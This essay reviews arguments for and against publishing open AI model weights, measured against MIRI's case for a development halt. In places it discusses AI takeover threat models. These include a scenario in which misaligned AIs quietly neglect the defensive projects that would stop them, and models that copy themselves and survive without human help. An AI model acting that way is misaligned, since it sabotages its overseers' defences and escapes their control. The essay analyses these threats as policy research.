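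Suppose one company sells access to a model that doubles the speed of AI research, and another publishes the weights of an equally good one. At release, the published weights give researchers little they could not already buy, so the marginal risk looks small. If governments order a halt a year later, they can make the first company switch off its model or block research requests, but they can do nothing about copies of the second model. A risk assessment made at release would therefore miss most of the damage that publishing the weights does to the halt.

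Small additions can also accumulate. If ten developers each publish a model slightly better than the last, every release may pass the test even though together they make a halt unenforceable.

Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with hypotheticals, so an analyst could compare a future halt in which the weights are public with one in which they are not. The result would depend on how likely a halt is. Someone who thinks governments will never agree to one would put the added risk from public weights near zero. The framework is therefore consistent with all of MIRI's premises. To apply it to a halt, researchers would need to test how far a small group could get in banned research with a public model and a few unmonitored chips.

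### Power in the hands of a few companies

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argued mainly against a proposal to license the most powerful models. Many of the proposal's supporters had ties to OpenAI or Google. Howard, who co-founded the teaching organisation fast.ai, reasons that nobody can make a general-purpose tool impossible to misuse, so a government that insists on preventing misuse has to stop people from using the full model and give them a narrow service, such as ChatGPT, instead.

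People inside the company still have the full model. They can study it, modify it and use it to build better ones, so their advantage grows. Anyone else who wants that advantage has to steal a model or train one, and Howard thought training one would cost about $100 million. He concludes that the rich and the unscrupulous would end up with the most powerful technology, while most of the people who might defend society would have only the restricted version.

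Howard also rejects MIRI's first premise, that governments can enforce limits by watching large clusters of chips. He argued that people could pool their gaming computers over the internet to train a model, and that only bombing data centres and monitoring every computer would stop them. Based on MIRI's estimate of what consumer hardware can do, matching the 100,000 chips used to train a leading model in mid-2025 would take between 300,000 and a million home computers, joined by connections far slower than those in a data centre. Howard's objection would be much stronger if someone trained a leading model this way.

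Ben Brooks, a Harvard fellow who used to lead public policy at the model developer Stability AI, made a later version of the case in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). He noticed that OpenAI and Meta were both moving toward publishing weaker models and keeping their best ones private. If that continues, he expects "digital feudalism", in which small businesses and public agencies have to automate their work with tools they rent from a handful of companies and cannot inspect or adapt. Konwinski (2026) makes a similar complaint about science in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, arguing that there is no open research ecosystem if the best researchers can reach the frontier only by joining one of a few secretive laboratories.

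Brooks accepts that open models are easier to misuse and may be impossible to withdraw. He would still permit powerful ones by default, restricting them only on strong evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. He would let governments require outside testing before release, but the developer would apparently still decide whether to release the model.

He therefore disputes MIRI's fourth premise, that some models are dangerous to run. In August 2025 he thought even the best ones gave bad actors only negligible advantages. This could be settled by measuring how much models help attackers, and later measurements in computer security count against his view. His standard also has a problem NTIA acknowledged in its own, which is that the evidence may arrive only after a model is released.

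Brooks has come close to commenting on MIRI's position once, in a Lawfare interview. He described people who think nobody should develop such unpredictable models at all, and said he had "a lot of respect" for that view.

The concentration argument is strongest against a policy of closing weights while companies keep improving their models. Under a halt, nobody could train a stronger model, so the insiders' advantage would stop growing. But it could last for decades, since the companies with the best private models could keep them and would face no new competitors.

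Barnett and Scher doubt that a lightly regulated market spreads power much. They expect massive economic inequality even with many AI developers, and point out that people who want to seize power could still use tools such as extortion. They call the net effect on the distribution of power "unclear", which seems fair because neither side offers a measurement.

### Resilience and defensive technology

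Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who both worked on the marginal-risk paper, go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think trying to limit who has powerful AI makes society less safe. They use "nonproliferation" to mean any policy with that aim, including licences, export controls and bans on open weights.

Some critics argue that restrictions on powerful model weights are brittle. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need increasingly harsh measures to maintain the restrictions. If a model then leaked, a society that had relied on keeping it secret would have few other defences. Dependence on a few models also means that one flaw can affect everyone, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

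Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they propose using AI to find weaknesses in the systems of hospitals, schools and power grids before attackers do. They would also screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks. These measures help whether or not the attacker used AI. There is a precedent in software, where freely available tools have for years found flaws far faster than people can, and defenders have made those tools part of their normal work. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this change was painful at first and that the US government has invested little in resilience so far.

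Some critics estimate that nonproliferation would gain a few months at most, because open-weight models follow closed ones that quickly. But that estimate is based on conditions in which everyone keeps training. Under a halt, inspectors would try to stop developers who are behind as well as those in the lead, so the present lag doesn't show how long a halt could last.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, which contradicts MIRI's first premise. For now, MIRI's argument is stronger than theirs on new training runs but weaker on models that are already public.

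Their deeper disagreement is about superintelligence. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether its true probability is above zero. They also reject the kind of estimate behind Scher and colleagues' 10% argument, because neither similar past events nor a precise model supports it. Yet they grant that if future AI is a superintelligence, nonproliferation may be necessary, and that promoting open models could "risk unleashing out-of-control superintelligence". They still recommend cautiously promoting open models while governments prepare to change course.

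This concession is large because readers who share MIRI's view of superintelligence can accept almost everything else Narayanan and Kapoor say and still conclude that the most powerful weights should stay closed. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, while MIRI expects engineers to fail to solve it. Evidence on whether developers can reliably detect deception as models become more capable would help decide between these views.

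Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, assumes for the sake of argument that superintelligence will arrive. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) answers a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Buterin objects that the leading AI in the scenario becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defences barely improve.

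Buterin estimates what defenders might achieve by multiplying three guesses. Better air in buildings could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate testing by a factor of 3, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5, which together make 18. In a population without immunity, a person with measles infects up to about 18 others, so these measures would bring that down to about one, the point at which an outbreak stops growing. People would first have to install the equipment in much of the world, but Buterin argues that an economy able to cover forests with solar panels by 2030 could also install filters.

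He thinks defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. He considers hostility to open weights risky because it could leave defenders with much weaker AI than the leader. But he also wants superintelligence to arrive more slowly, and would not speed up frontier AI merely because the result was open. He suggests a treaty on the most advanced hardware as the least intrusive way to slow development. So he supports something like MIRI's controls on chips but rejects its caution about weights.

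Barnett and Scher had already replied to an earlier form of this idea, which Buterin published in 2023 and his followers call defensive acceleration. They argue that some weapons, such as biological ones, are much easier to make than to stop, and that defence would have to work in every field where an attack could be catastrophic. Retaliation would not deter a terrorist who expects to die in the attack. They say strict controls on dangerous supplies would help but would probably require much more government involvement.

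Amodei gave a more specific version in a statement published by Anthropic in July 2026. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even at the pace of the US Covid vaccine programme. Amodei has a commercial interest in the subject because he sells access to closed models, but the difference in speed between attack and defence does not depend on his motives.

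Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed with Buterin that hostility to open source was becoming riskier, but doubted that defences would arrive in time. In his scenario, nobody knows how to make an AI loyal, so the strongest AIs could work on many defensive projects but neglect the few that would stop them. People would struggle to tell this neglect from an honest difference in priorities.

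Yudkowsky joined the discussion without having read the essay. He asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of psychosis brought on by AI, and observed that governments had not shut down risky virus research after Covid. The US government later banned federal funding for the most dangerous such research, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026). But the ban came about six years after the pandemic began and leaves other funders free to continue, so the example still mostly supports Yudkowsky's point.

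Governments could check whether defence is keeping up by counting the buildings with filtered air and the DNA suppliers that screen orders, and by measuring the time from identifying a new virus to vaccinating people. If public models can guide an amateur through a biological attack before those defences exist, Buterin's case for openness fails in biology, even if it succeeds in computer security.

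### Critics who fear a takeover

In July 2026, after reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, Microsoft, NVIDIA and many other technology companies signed a letter supporting open weights. Some supporters suspected that people worried about AI extinction were behind the talk of a ban. In August, Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that most AI safety organisations were quietly neutral, and that the few whose policies would rule out open weights treated this as collateral damage. This fits MIRI fairly well, because its drafts restrict training and contain no explicit rule on releasing weights.

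Alexander is neutral too, although he objected to OpenAI's plans for openness in 2015. He explains that people then expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with a copy could become a frontier developer. He says that today someone with the weights can use a model but cannot improve on it. This is roughly true for an individual, but not for a company with enough chips.

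He thinks the lag of about six months between closed and open models limits the threat of takeover. If companies had aligned their closed models and the open ones were dangerous, the closed models could use those months to warn people and prepare defences. They would still have the advantage after that.

Alexander's argument depends on closed models staying ahead of public ones, which might slowly catch up during a long halt. It is therefore a reason to worry less about open weights if development continues, but it is less reassuring to someone who expects a halt.

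He finds misuse more troubling, but would wait for an early warning, which he calls the first foreshock, before campaigning for a ban. He predicts that criminals will use open models for hacking, that the damage will reach billions of dollars, and that governments will then ban the models. He expects biological attacks to give a similar warning. Non-state biological attacks have usually killed nobody, and he thinks AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He expects governments to panic as soon as a small AI-assisted attack kills two people. Campaigning now would use up political support that he would rather save for addressing the risk of AI takeover, which he thinks may come without warning.

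Alexander raises the best objection to his plan himself. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the stage when AI-assisted attacks are harmless and the stage when they are catastrophic. His plan also has a weakness in MIRI's terms, since a ban imposed after an early attack would come too late for the models already published. He doesn't think governments have to act before release, and their response to early attacks will show whether he is right. One early case does not support him, because the congressional chairmen who described the attack on South Korean banks still want more American open-weight models.

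In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considered models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimated that publishing their weights would kill about 100,000 people a year on average. Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like Covid, which he says killed about 30 million people. He thought the models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. A rise of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his total implies a rise of about 0.3 points, or some chance of a much deadlier outbreak.

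Greenblatt nevertheless thought that publishing the models would probably do more good than harm. He expects open weights to reduce the risk of takeover because they help outside researchers study AI safety and make the public more aware of what AI can do. He puts expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. A year's toll of 100,000 deaths is one part in 16,000 of that number, so even a tiny reduction in the larger risk would outweigh it.

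The same arithmetic can support MIRI's position. If publication made a successful halt only slightly less likely, and a halt would prevent a takeover, the harm could also exceed one part in 16,000. Greenblatt does not count this effect, and his estimates are too rough to show which change is larger. He also didn't recommend campaigning for release, which he called "paying a large tax in blood".

He says he would change his mind once a model can make algorithmic progress about 1.5 times as fast, or can copy itself and survive without human help, because release would then probably be harmful. If better algorithms normally cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year, progress 1.5 times as fast would cut it by a factor of about 5.2. His threshold of 1.5 is much stricter than the fivefold acceleration of AI research that Barnett and Scher give as an example, although the two measures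 are not identical.

Greenblatt therefore accepts that sufficiently capable weights should stay closed, and disagrees with MIRI mainly about strategy. He saw little need to campaign because he thought large companies would probably not publish models that capable. That expectation is less reassuring now that an open-weight model has matched the computer security skills of a model that an American company withheld. Tests of how much the best public models speed up AI research would show how close those models are to his limit.

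### What open weights give safety researchers

Greenblatt's calculation depends heavily on the value of safety research outside the AI companies. With the weights, researchers can fine-tune a model however they like, study a version that never refuses, and examine its internal workings as it runs. Kapoor and colleagues add that companies regularly retire closed models, which prevents other scientists from repeating experiments on them. They also caution that some questions, such as how a model acquired a bias, require the training data as well as the weights. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if only a few companies can build advanced models, only their employees will have the deep access that safety research requires.

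It is less clear that researchers need the most powerful open models. One commenter on Greenblatt's post looked for safety research that used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and found very little. Researchers were using versions with 8 or 32 billion weights. Another person cited work on models with 70 billion weights and predicted that researchers would move to somewhat larger ones. Both comments date from 2025, and a count of recent papers would be better evidence than either.

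If small models provide most of the benefit, developers could keep the largest ones closed without much harm to outside research. The commenter also thought developers could more easily leave dangerous biology out of small models, because customers who want broad knowledge prefer large ones. However, some problems may appear only in the most capable models, and research on small ones would miss them.

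Researchers can also examine a model's internals without anyone publishing the weights. Mowshowitz supports giving them this access to models that are too dangerous or too valuable to publish. He warns that the weights could still leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did after Meta gave researchers download links. In 2024, MIRI asked the US government to fund such access. Greenblatt says that better access from companies would make open weights much less valuable for safety. Somebody would still have to choose which researchers get access, and Howard and Brooks would object to leaving that choice to the companies that the research might embarrass.

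### Can a law spare open models?

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, comes closest to MIRI's view. He says a law can do "at most one" of two things: always let anyone publish any open model, or deal with catastrophic risks. He was responding to people who want both and who oppose any bill that might one day restrict open models, even if it doesn't restrict them now. He gives the example of the AI Kill Switch Act, which he supports but which covers only models that a company hosts, not copies that other people have downloaded.

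He qualifies this claim, saying that the level at which open models become too dangerous has proved higher than he expected, and that someone might reasonably decide an unsafe release is worth the risk. But he thinks that once sufficiently advanced weights are public, people will either lose control or have to accept heavy surveillance, and that keeping the model closed would have left everyone freer. This is close to MIRI's sixth premise. It also reverses the argument about concentrated power, because on this view openness now leads to more state control later.

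As a rule of logic, "at most one" is too strong. For example, a law could require DNA suppliers to screen their orders, which would reduce a catastrophic risk without restricting any model. Mowshowitz is right only if such measures fail against very capable AI, so his disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor depends on whether defence can keep up with attack.

In his July statement, Amodei takes a position between them. He says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights, and he calls models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, is released, and he believes China might cooperate. He leaves open whether new training methods could make powerful weights safe to publish. If they cannot, his tests could keep such weights closed without a general ban. Alexander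 saw the same implication, because the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

Others would publish the weights of powerful models after a delay. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) looks for a path between fully open and fully closed models. In *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo says he would ideally like open models to trail the frontier by a year or two, so that the world can evaluate and prepare for the risks. He doubts that a rogue open model could gain much power by spreading across the internet, and worries more about AIs deployed inside influential institutions. But he also describes the human body as a fixed and very vulnerable target for new weapons.

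Open-weight developers now follow the frontier within months, so governments would probably have to enforce a delay as long as Ngo's. The extra time would help people prepare for misuse, but it would protect a halt only if the halt began before the delay ended.
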